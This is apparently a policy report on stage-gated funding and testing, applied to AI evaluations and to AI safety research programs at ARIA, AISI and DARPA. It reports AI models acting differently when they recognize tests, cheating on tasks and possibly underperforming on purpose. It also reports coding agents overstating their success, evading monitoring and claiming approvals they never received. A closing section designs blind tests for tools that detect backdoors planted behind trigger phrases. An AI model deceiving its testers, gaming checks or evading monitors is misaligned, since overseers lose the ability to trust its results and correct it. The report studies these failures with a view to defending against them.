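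A new official often inherits the institution's commitment to a program along with the job. ARPA-E's projects were no more likely to end early after a change of program director, and Sentinel has survived gate reviews by officials of three successive administrations. A new official also knows less about the project's history and depends on the program office for information. Changing the official therefore helps most when the obstacle to ending a program is one person's reputation.

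Experiments give some support for writing the stopping rule in advance. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people who had set a minimum target beforehand put less money into a failing choice. A rule also lets an official stop a program without blaming anyone. But a rigid rule can end projects that would have recovered. About a third of ARPA-E's red-rated projects began to recover within three months.

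The Nunn-McCurdy and NASA laws avoid that danger by triggering a review instead of a cancellation, but they set only the amount of growth that triggers it. A more useful rule would also specify what to do next. Before Sentinel's new Milestone B decision, for example, the Air Force could state that if the prototype indicates each silo will cost more than a certain amount, it will pause construction and keep the Minuteman in service longer while it redesigns the silo. An official who wanted to continue anyway would have to explain publicly why that limit no longer applied.

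A funded alternative does more than either of these because it changes which decision is right. In the radar example, the Army should finish if it has no upgrade and stop if it has one, regardless of who is in charge or what rule it wrote. The Space Force could end its failing GPS control system in 2026 because it could improve the existing one, although the satellites already in orbit will not be able to use some of their most advanced features. NASA could bring Starliner home without its crew because SpaceX had a capsule that could carry them.

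Falling budgets may have a similar effect, because an official who can no longer fund both a weak program and a better one has to choose between them and cuts the weak one. An alternative with its own budget line forces the same comparison even when money is plentiful.

Developing rival designs, as the Army did before choosing the Javelin, costs little compared with the missile, but building two complete nuclear missile systems in order to cancel one would be too expensive. For projects that large, the affordable alternative is usually to keep the old system running. The agency can estimate that cost in advance and buy the parts with long delivery times, so that it can still keep the old system if the new one gets bad results.

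## How AI evaluations differ from hardware tests

A gate works only if the test result still describes the product when an official signs the decision. This is usually true of a missile or a radar. A written specification defines what counts as a failure, and the units that troops receive match the ones tested. Engineers know roughly where and how people will use the product, and it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

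Hardware makers can break these assumptions too. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests, after researchers had measured far higher emissions on the road. But all of these assumptions are less reliable for a general-purpose AI model, even when nobody is cheating.

An AI model has no single specification. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and that no standard test exists for vehicles in general. The same AI model may draft memos, write software and steer a robot, so each test needs its own definition of a right answer, and customers will find uses that no tester thought of.

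### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test. It could act well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it expects nobody to get hurt. In a test of a dangerous ability, it could do poorly on purpose.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were asked to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. A model would probably notice fewer tests if it weren't asked to look for them. The scores could also be too low if a model hid what it knew,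 which the researchers couldn't check.

Other researchers look for unprompted signs, in a model's written reasoning or internal activity, that it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. In 43% of its behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic linked such signs to a choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no measured awareness of tests to nearly the US level within a few months.

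Written signs that a model has noticed a test can become rarer, though. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice fewer tests, or it may just mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that such rates may be unreliable.

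How recognizing a test affects the results is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulated hazardous tasks and found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, and then followed the operator's instruction anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If that pattern held generally, tests would make models look safer than they are.

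At OpenAI, the error went the other way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

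A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this finding. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the test measured behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, showed little change, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers a single task.

Officials can't apply a standard correction to test scores because the error can go in either direction and change between model versions. Training can also make scores harder to interpret. OpenAI reduced covert misbehavior in its models by training against it, but the training also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests, as *The Evaluation Differential* points out.

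More realistic tests help somewhat. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated tester the instructions, tools and code from real products. Their measure of how well its transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The cheating rate did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests.

### How hard the testers try

A tester who fails to get a model to do something has learned only that those attempts failed. The instructions, the tools, the number of tries and the amount of computation all affect the score. Testers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a model can really do.

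Li and colleagues ran into this problem when measuring how well models can spot tests. Earlier researchers had used a fixed set of questions, chosen partly because it worked well on GPT-4.1. On other models, it understated this ability by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. Li and colleagues instead searched for the best questions for each model by trying every combination of up to five from a list of 20, about 21,700 combinations per model.

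A higher effort setting doesn't always produce a higher score, so testers have to try several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first reported that Fable 5 did best at maximum effort on the Vending-Bench benchmark. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to the "high" setting. Scores also depend on the software around the model. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its test setup for that coding benchmark in February 2026, so comparing scores from before and after is risky.

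Testers also have to decide whether one success in several tries counts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time, but five times in a row only 33% of the time. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap of this kind in every model it covers, and that consistency had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months. For a dangerous ability, the chance of at least one success is the relevant number, because an attacker can keep trying. A hospital that wants to rely on the agent should look at the chance that it succeeds every time.

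A criterion such as "the model cannot break into a protected network" needs to specify how many hours the testers will spend, which tools they will give the model and how many attempts it gets. Otherwise a developer could pass by hiring testers who give up early.

### Benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI introduced in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one. Developers used it widely to measure progress. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

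The company had reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct solutions. In one case, a fix could pass only if it included a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

Those 82 problems make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would have scored about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

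Models had also seen some of the answers in training, because the problems come from public code that companies train on. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient, which may explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is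 broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The Pentagon can set a criterion for a missile test years ahead of a milestone because a tank doesn't get easier to hit after earlier missiles have hit it. OpenAI, by contrast, used the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as its standard for 18 months and its replacement for about five. If an agency writes a public benchmark score into a three-year research contract, the score may mean little by the final gate.

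The agency could commission its own problems and keep them secret, much as OpenAI now favors privately written tests. But outsiders can't check secret problems, and experienced engineers needed repeated reviews to find the faults in these two public sets. A secret set needs its own independent audit, and the agency should replace problems once a developer has seen them.

### The product changes between reviews

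Readiness ratings and tests of AI models both go out of date within months. In 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. By mid-November the company had also released Opus 5.5 and two updates each of Fable and Mythos. A government evaluation that took three months could easily describe a model that the company had already replaced.

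A product can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic (2026) reported on June 11, two days after the card came out, that it had changed the safeguards on using the model to develop advanced AI. Some of Fable 5's safeguards also pass flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Most other testers used Anthropic's developer interface, which refused flagged requests instead. They could count a refusal as a failure or retry the task with Opus 4.8, so two competent testers could publish different scores for the same product.

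AI companies keep up with their own releases partly by arguing that a new model resembles one they have already assessed. The Opus 5 card relies in part on the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Aircraft makers argue similarly when they modify a certified design. The argument works if a small change to the design causes only a small change in behavior, which is less certain with AI. In peralice's test, mentioning that the task measured behavior cut the cheating rate by 4 percentage points in Fable 5.1 and by 27 in Fable 5.2.

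An approval should name the safeguards as well as the model version, and officials should decide in advance which changes require a full new test and which need only a quick check.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Some failures are acceptable only if they almost never happen, and simple statistics limit what a test can show about them. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

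(1 − p)^n

By convention, testers report the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, a tester can claim a rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

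Engineers who build safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, often express such targets as safety integrity levels. The table takes the levels from Khlaaf and Myers West and adds the number of clean trials that would show a system meets or exceeds each one.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
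| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Firing 30,000 missiles to test one design is impractical, so hardware engineers test parts separately and combine the results. If a missile has two independent safety catches and each fails less than once in 100 times, both will fail together less than once in 10,000. A few hundred trials of each catch are enough to check this. The same reasoning could apply to an AI model's own refusals and a separate monitor, provided they don't tend to fail on the same inputs.

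AI has an advantage over hardware because testers can run software thousands of times. At $1 per trial, 30,000 trials cost $30,000. If an agent works for hours on each task and each trial costs perhaps $100, the total is $3 million, which is still cheap by Pentagon standards.

The trials must be independent, however, and often they are not. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and have a computer reword each one 100 times. That makes 30,000 trials, but a model that handles one version of a scenario safely will probably handle most of the others safely too. The formula for the effective size of a panel of judges gives a rough estimate of how many independent trials these are worth. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, each group of 100 is worth about nine independent trials. The whole set is then worth about 2,750, and the bound is about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

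The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, and one in 1,000 is an attempt to get around its safeguards. If the safeguards fail on 10% of those, the chatbot fails 100 times a day, or once in 10,000 requests. A test of 30,000 ordinary requests would reveal none of these failures, while a test of 300 hostile ones would produce about 30. Testers who know which requests are risky can therefore learn much more from far fewer trials. But the share of hostile requests can rise after release, and the people sending them get better at evading safeguards.

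If a developer finds a failure, fixes it and reruns the same trials, the new results do not establish the bound either, because the fix may work only on the old cases. The second run has to use new ones.

### Finding nothing, or showing that a safeguard works

Most hardware gates require a success, such as a missile hitting a tank. An AI model passes a test for a dangerous ability when testers fail to find that ability. The false pass rate is the chance that testers miss an ability the model has, which depends on how well they elicit it. Kaur noted that a developer can estimate this rate by running the same test on a model known to have the ability.

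In a safeguard test, testers assume that the model has the ability and check whether the safeguard stops people from using it. They can make a known number of attacks and count how many the safeguard blocks, so a pass looks more like a pass in a hardware test. But if the testers are less skilled or less patient than real attackers, the safeguard will look stronger than it is.

Testers can easily confuse a model's ability with the effect of its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, and Fable 5 is the one for general use. If Fable 5 scores badly on a hacking test, the model may be a poor hacker, or its safeguards may have blocked the task. Testing the ability requires a version without those safeguards, which outside testers couldn't simply get because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public.

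Safeguard results and capability results stop being valid for different reasons. A new trick can defeat a safeguard overnight, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. An earlier finding of "no dangerous ability" can become irrelevant without any attack, because a new model is more capable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. If a hospital had approved Opus 5 because it was too weak at hacking to be dangerous, it could not approve Mythos 5.1 on the same grounds and would need evidence about safeguards instead.

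### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in some industries use safety cases as a basis for approval. The developer must connect each test result to a claim, so a reviewer can see which claims have no supporting evidence.

A hospital might make a safety case that its AI assistant shows a patient's record to the wrong person in fewer than one session in 10,000. It could support this with 30,000 realistic test sessions without such an error, and with its ordinary access software, which opens only the records of a doctor's own patients. The case should also list what would defeat it, such as the model having recognized the tests or the supplier having replaced the model since. The access software is probably the strongest part of the case, because it works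 the same way whatever the model does.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview comes close to a published safety case. It describes specific ways the model could cause harm, explains how Anthropic assessed the risk, and examines evidence from training and from tests of relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets. One part covers the risk that training had contaminated the evidence by making the model look good on the measures without making it safer.

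Such arguments still have serious limits. The developer usually writes them and controls most of the evidence. Li and colleagues warn that a safety case built on a test the model can easily recognize must allow for the model behaving differently in real use. The conclusions can also change quickly. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its conclusion in response to new evidence. But without numbers for "low" and "very low," an official can't tell how big the change was or whether the new level is acceptable.

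### The dispute over risk thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that many AI systems would fail the military's long-standing safety engineering requirements. They say AI companies avoid this outcome by redefining terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and by appealing to an arms race with China.

In nuclear power, society first decided how much risk it would tolerate, and engineers then had to show that a plant stayed within that limit. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West's main objection to Google DeepMind's safety framework is that it reverses this order by using the safety case to produce the target. The companies that profit from a system then also decide how much danger the public should accept.

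They also cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. They write that it tested general capabilities instead of starting from military safety standards, and that it ended with the creation of an office for rapid experimentation.

Recent results support the claim that some AI systems would fail hardware safety standards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in at least 24% of its hazardous robot tasks, while the lowest safety integrity level allows a failure rate of at most 10%. The comparison is loose, because engineers devised the levels for equipment with one clearly defined job. The acceptable error rate also depends on how a system is used. A model that makes a mistake in 2% of cases may be fine for drafting memos but unacceptable for choosing targets. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly insist that safety depends on context.

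The paper is less convincing when it dismisses companies' tests for dangerous abilities as speculative. By 2026 Anthropic was withholding one configuration of its best model from the public. The paper also has more evidence that vocabulary changed than that anyone lowered an AI threshold, since no agreed threshold existed. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office and Congress's weaker rule for Milestone B, neither of which is in the paper, are better evidence that the government has been asking for less proof.

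Developers can reply that no test before release will reproduce what thousands of people do with a product, so the best test available is to release it in small steps and watch closely. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents, turned those failures into new tests, and found that doing better on them led to safer behavior in real use. Only a study of real use can measure how often agents misbehave in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents, for example, claimed an approval they had never received.

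Real use also supplies trials quickly and under the right conditions. A pilot in which 1,000 employees each run ten sessions a day produces 30,000 sessions in three days. But monitoring can miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles, and the pilot must run for six days to support the same claim.

Khlaaf and Myers West could accept much of this if the agency published, before the pilot began, the failure rate that would end it. Without that number, a staged release has the same weakness as the Pentagon's rapid pathway, where programs that miss their aims can continue elsewhere. Staged release also suits only harms that are small enough to learn from. The agency can learn from a memo leaked during the pilot, and the harm is tolerable. A skilled attacker who strikes once a year probably won't break in during a six-day pilot, so the agency would have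 to look for that weakness with deliberate attacks before it gave the system access to anything important.

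## Funding AI safety research and test facilities in stages

Governments fund AI safety by paying researchers to invent methods, such as a way to find a flaw hidden inside a model, and by paying for shared facilities, such as secure test sites, where people can try those methods. The sums are small next to a weapons budget. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, estimates that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up about 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year, about what DARPA spent on its canceled seaplane.

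### ARIA cancels its largest award

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British funder that, like DARPA, lets program directors choose which teams to fund. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to let powerful AI help run systems such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, one organization would train AI to use them, and other teams would apply the results.

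ARIA planned to choose the AI training organization in two stages. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One nonprofit would then receive £18 million. In its call for the second stage, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked applicants to propose a metric for each of four technical objectives, measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and predict how much the metrics would improve as AI in general got better. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. Internal and external reviewers would help with the selection.

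ARIA canceled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the program director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would probably arrive without its money. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

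The first stage worked as an option should, since ARIA paid at most £1 million and kept the choice not to spend £18 million. But the proposals played no part in the decision. If ARIA had kept to its process, reviewers would have scored each team on its ability to deliver, its organization, its motivation and its benefit to the UK. None of those four criteria directly covered whether the work was still worth doing. In a field that moves this fast, every gate should include that question.

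Dalrymple had also designed the program, and people find it hard to end part of something they designed. It probably helped that the program kept the money. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. The cancellation hurt the applicants, who had been preparing proposals of up to 50 pages. If a funder cancels calls this late too often, good teams may stop applying.

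ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy. It let the first-phase teams finish their work and considered extensions only for a few that had made exceptional progress, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Outsiders can see little of how ARIA judges progress elsewhere in the program. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the theory projects as "closed," a label that doesn't distinguish finished projects from ones ARIA stopped.

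### Eight-week gates for security software

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams that use AI to write security software and prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. Such proofs used to take too long for most purposes. Verifying one small operating-system core of 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

The agency planned to pay three to six "blue teams" £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build the software, and one "red team" £2 million to £3 million to attack it. No organization may do both. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attacks, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The agency pays the red team per cycle under a service contract.

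ARIA will judge each blue team on how precise its specification is, how realistic its assumptions about attackers are, how well its software withstands the red team and how likely people are to use it. A team close to deployment may get more money. None of these criteria is numerical, so a team could satisfy them by choosing easier targets, though ARIA must approve each target. The red team can study the software while the blue teams build it, but has only one week per cycle to attack several teams' work, so a week without a successful attack is modest evidence that the software is secure. The best safeguard is that teams must publish their specifications and proofs, which anyone can then check.

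In December 2026 ARIA was accepting blue-team applications on a rolling basis and reviewing them every quarter. It warned that it might make no awards in some quarters, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. This option is useful because an agency that must spend a fixed sum by a fixed date will lower its standard when applications are weak.

### The AI Security Institute's grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, judges projects mostly before funding them. Its Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

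Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their full proposals with help from a research sponsor, as *The Alignment Project* describes. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The sponsors' help probably improved the proposals, but it also made them a worse guide to what the applicants could do alone.

The published timetable ends with a kickoff meeting, and successful teams have no second stage to advance to. AISI announced that another round would open in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. A small grant is more useful if a larger one may follow, because researchers will then choose experiments that could justify the larger one.

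AISI has more control over the money in its separate Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project. It pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work, and only if they submit reports on their milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. Grantees must also report on agreed performance metrics and attend progress meetings. This resembles NASA's milestone payments, except that NASA required teams to complete the milestones, not just report on them. AISI's conditions protect it from teams that do nothing, but less well from teams that work hard on an idea that has already failed.

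### DARPA's two AI assurance programs

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified program (AIQ) tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. It starts with guarantees about specific problems, then moves to classes of problems and to broader natural groupings of them.

AIQ has two 18-month phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*. One set of teams develops the theory. Another develops ways to evaluate AI models and works with a government team to test the theory teams' results at scale, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. Researchers report at meetings about every six months in the first phase, and the second phase ends with an evaluation meeting, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified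 (AIQ)*.

In DARPA's AIQ program, a separate evaluation team tests the theory teams' claims. A mathematician might prove that a model will answer at least 95% of a certain kind of question correctly, and the evaluation team can then give the model thousands of such questions. If it gets 80% right, either the proof has a mistake or one of its assumptions doesn't hold for real models. Either way, DARPA has paid only for a research contract when it finds the problem.

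The other program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays for a team that attacks military AI systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* explains that researchers have mostly tried such attacks in controlled simulated or physical settings, so nobody knows how much they matter in battle. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported that the plan was to prepare for four months and then run four exercises over nine months. The exercises would use unmanned ground vehicles to establish baseline scores for attackers and defenders.

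SABER is part research and part test service. DARPA can judge its attack techniques as research, by whether they work on a real vehicle. But the Pentagon's operational testers will need a team like SABER's for as long as the military buys AI, and a DARPA program ends after a few years, so another office would have to take over the team and fund it.

### Facilities need a different gate

An agency that stops funding a method that doesn't work loses only what it spent on that method. Closing a test facility also interrupts every project that relies on it, including the good ones. Suppose a site faces a review at the end of each year with a 20% chance of closure. A team planning three years of experiments there needs the site to pass two reviews, so it has a 64% chance of finishing (0.8²). A sensible team would go elsewhere, and the site would fail its next review for lack of users.

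Test results are also the wrong criterion, because a site may be doing its job perfectly even if every method tested there fails. If its budget depended on successes, its operators would have a reason to make the tests easier. The agency should instead check how many outside teams use the site, how long they wait, how often it is out of service, and whether a model gets the same score when the staff test it twice. Because a site can attract developers by being lenient, the agency can occasionally submit a model with a known flaw to see whether the staff find it.

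ARIA has taken roughly this approach to a test facility. In 2026 it looked for one partner to run the Arena, a shared testing site for its Scaling Trust program, on a budget of about £10 million over three years. The partner's contract would last 12 months, and ARIA could extend it based on performance, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A year is short for a facility that users must rely on, so the arrangement makes more sense if ARIA means to replace a weak operator and keep the site open.

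In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a new test bed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which it will expand in four phases (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on secret data so that the models can't have trained on the answers. The first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST will accept very few outside tests and models until it has refined its procedures, and a few more in the second phase.

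That test bed measures how well models perform, and none of its first three tasks tests safety. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests the safety of the most advanced models under agreements with developers. CAISI depends on NIST's annual budget, so Congress decides whether it gets more money, without having to review any specified evidence first. AISI is in a similar position. In October 2026 the British government promised it an additional £120 million amid concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Public alarm can raise a testing budget quickly, but the budget may shrink once the alarm fades.

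| Program | Money | What leads to more money | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, AI training (canceled) | £1 million for up to five teams, then £18 million for one | A full proposal, metrics and £3.6 million from others | Program director, advised by reviewers |
| ARIA, security software | £20 million | Verified software that survives attack and has likely users | ARIA's program team, using red-team reports |
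| AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in the first round | Success in a later competition, if there is one | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Up to £200,000 per project | Milestone reports, for each monthly payment | AISI |
| DARPA, AIQ | Two 18-month phases | Theory that holds up in other teams' tests | DARPA, using those tests |
| ARIA, Arena | About £10 million over three years | Good performance in the first 12 months | ARIA |
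| CAISI | Part of NIST's budget | No set evidence | Congress |

### Proposals are hard to judge

Research methods suit small early investments partly because it is hard to predict which will work. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency wants to know how far it can trust its judges. A panel of experts picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs, then several AI models and another human expert choose from the same pairs. To use illustrative figures, the best model might match the panel 60% of the time and the human expert 77%.

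The model's 60% would be barely better than guessing. On 92 pairs, that is about 55 matches, and coin flips would produce at least 55 about 4% of the time. Because this is the best score among several models, it is more likely to be luck than the same score from a single model chosen beforehand. An agency with that result shouldn't let the model choose its grants.

The human does better but still disagrees with the panel about one time in four. If three people each had a 77% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 87% of the time. Agreeing with experts doesn't guarantee picking the research that later succeeds. At ARPA-E, projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the rest.

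An agency can use expert opinion to choose eight teams for a $200,000 trial, where a mistake is cheap, but it should have test results before it spends $4 million on one of them. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) similarly proposes that US agencies use small, fast grants for fundamental research and save milestone-based funding for problems with clear technical targets.

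### A worked example: finding hidden flaws

Suppose an agency wants a tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models. For example, a model might write secure software unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it leaves an opening for an attacker. The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative.

The agency hires a separate tester to build some models with planted flaws and some without. The tool must identify the flawed models, and only the tester knows which ones they are.

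| Stage | Funding for teams | Tester's budget | Blind test | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (6 months) | $200,000 each for eight teams | $0.4 million | 20 flawed and 20 clean small models | At least 14 flaws found, at most 4 false alarms |
| 2 (12 months) | $1 million each for up to three teams | $0.6 million | 100 flawed and 100 clean models; half the flaws are of kinds the teams have never seen | At least 80 flaws found, including 35 of the 50 unfamiliar ones; at most 5 false alarms |
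| 3 (12 months) | $4 million for one team | $1 million | 30 flawed and 30 clean large models; attackers with a copy of the tool hide the flaws | At least 20 flaws found, at most 2 false alarms |

The whole program costs at most $10.6 million. If no team passes the first test, the agency has spent $2 million.

The Stage 1 pass marks let through most promising tools and stop most weak ones. A good tool, which finds 85% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, passes about 94% of the time. A mediocre one, which finds 60% and wrongly flags 25%, passes about 10% of the time. A tool that guesses has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing. If one team in five has a good tool and the others have mediocre ones, about two of the eight teams will pass, and each tool that passes has a 69% chance of being good.

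Stage 2 allows far fewer false alarms, because hidden flaws are probably rare in real models. If one model in 100 has a flaw, the good tool from Stage 1 would raise about 12 false alarms for every real flaw it found, and its users would soon ignore it. It would meet the Stage 2 limit of five false alarms in 100 only about 6% of the time, so the team has to improve it.

Stage 3 comes closest to the real problem. Someone who hides a flaw on purpose will try to get it past the available detectors, and a tool that finds only carelessly hidden flaws could lead people to trust a dangerous model.

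The agency writes the stopping rule into the contracts before the tester builds any models:

- A team that misses a pass mark gets no more money. It may retake the test once, within three months, on newly built models.
- If no team passes, the program ends and the tester publishes the results.
- The program also ends if a general-purpose AI model that anyone can use finds as many flaws, with as few false alarms, as the best team's tool.
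- Nobody may change a pass mark once the tester has started work.

The third rule comes from ARIA's experience. A drawback of the retake in the first rule is that it raises a mediocre tool's chance of passing Stage 1 from 10% to about 20%. An official who didn't choose the teams applies the rules and must publish a reason for any exception.

### How a team could inflate its result

The most likely problem is that a tool detects the wrong thing. Planting a flaw in a model usually requires extra training. If the clean models get none, a tool could score perfectly just by detecting extra training. Such a tool would be useless on real models, nearly all of which have had extra training of some kind. The tester should therefore give the clean models the same amount of harmless training.

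A team could also leave out the hard cases. If its tool finds 12 of 20 flaws, it falls short of the pass mark of 14. But if the team declares six of the eight it missed "outside the tool's scope," it can report 12 out of 14, or 86%. If the tool doesn't score a model, the rules should count that as a wrong answer.

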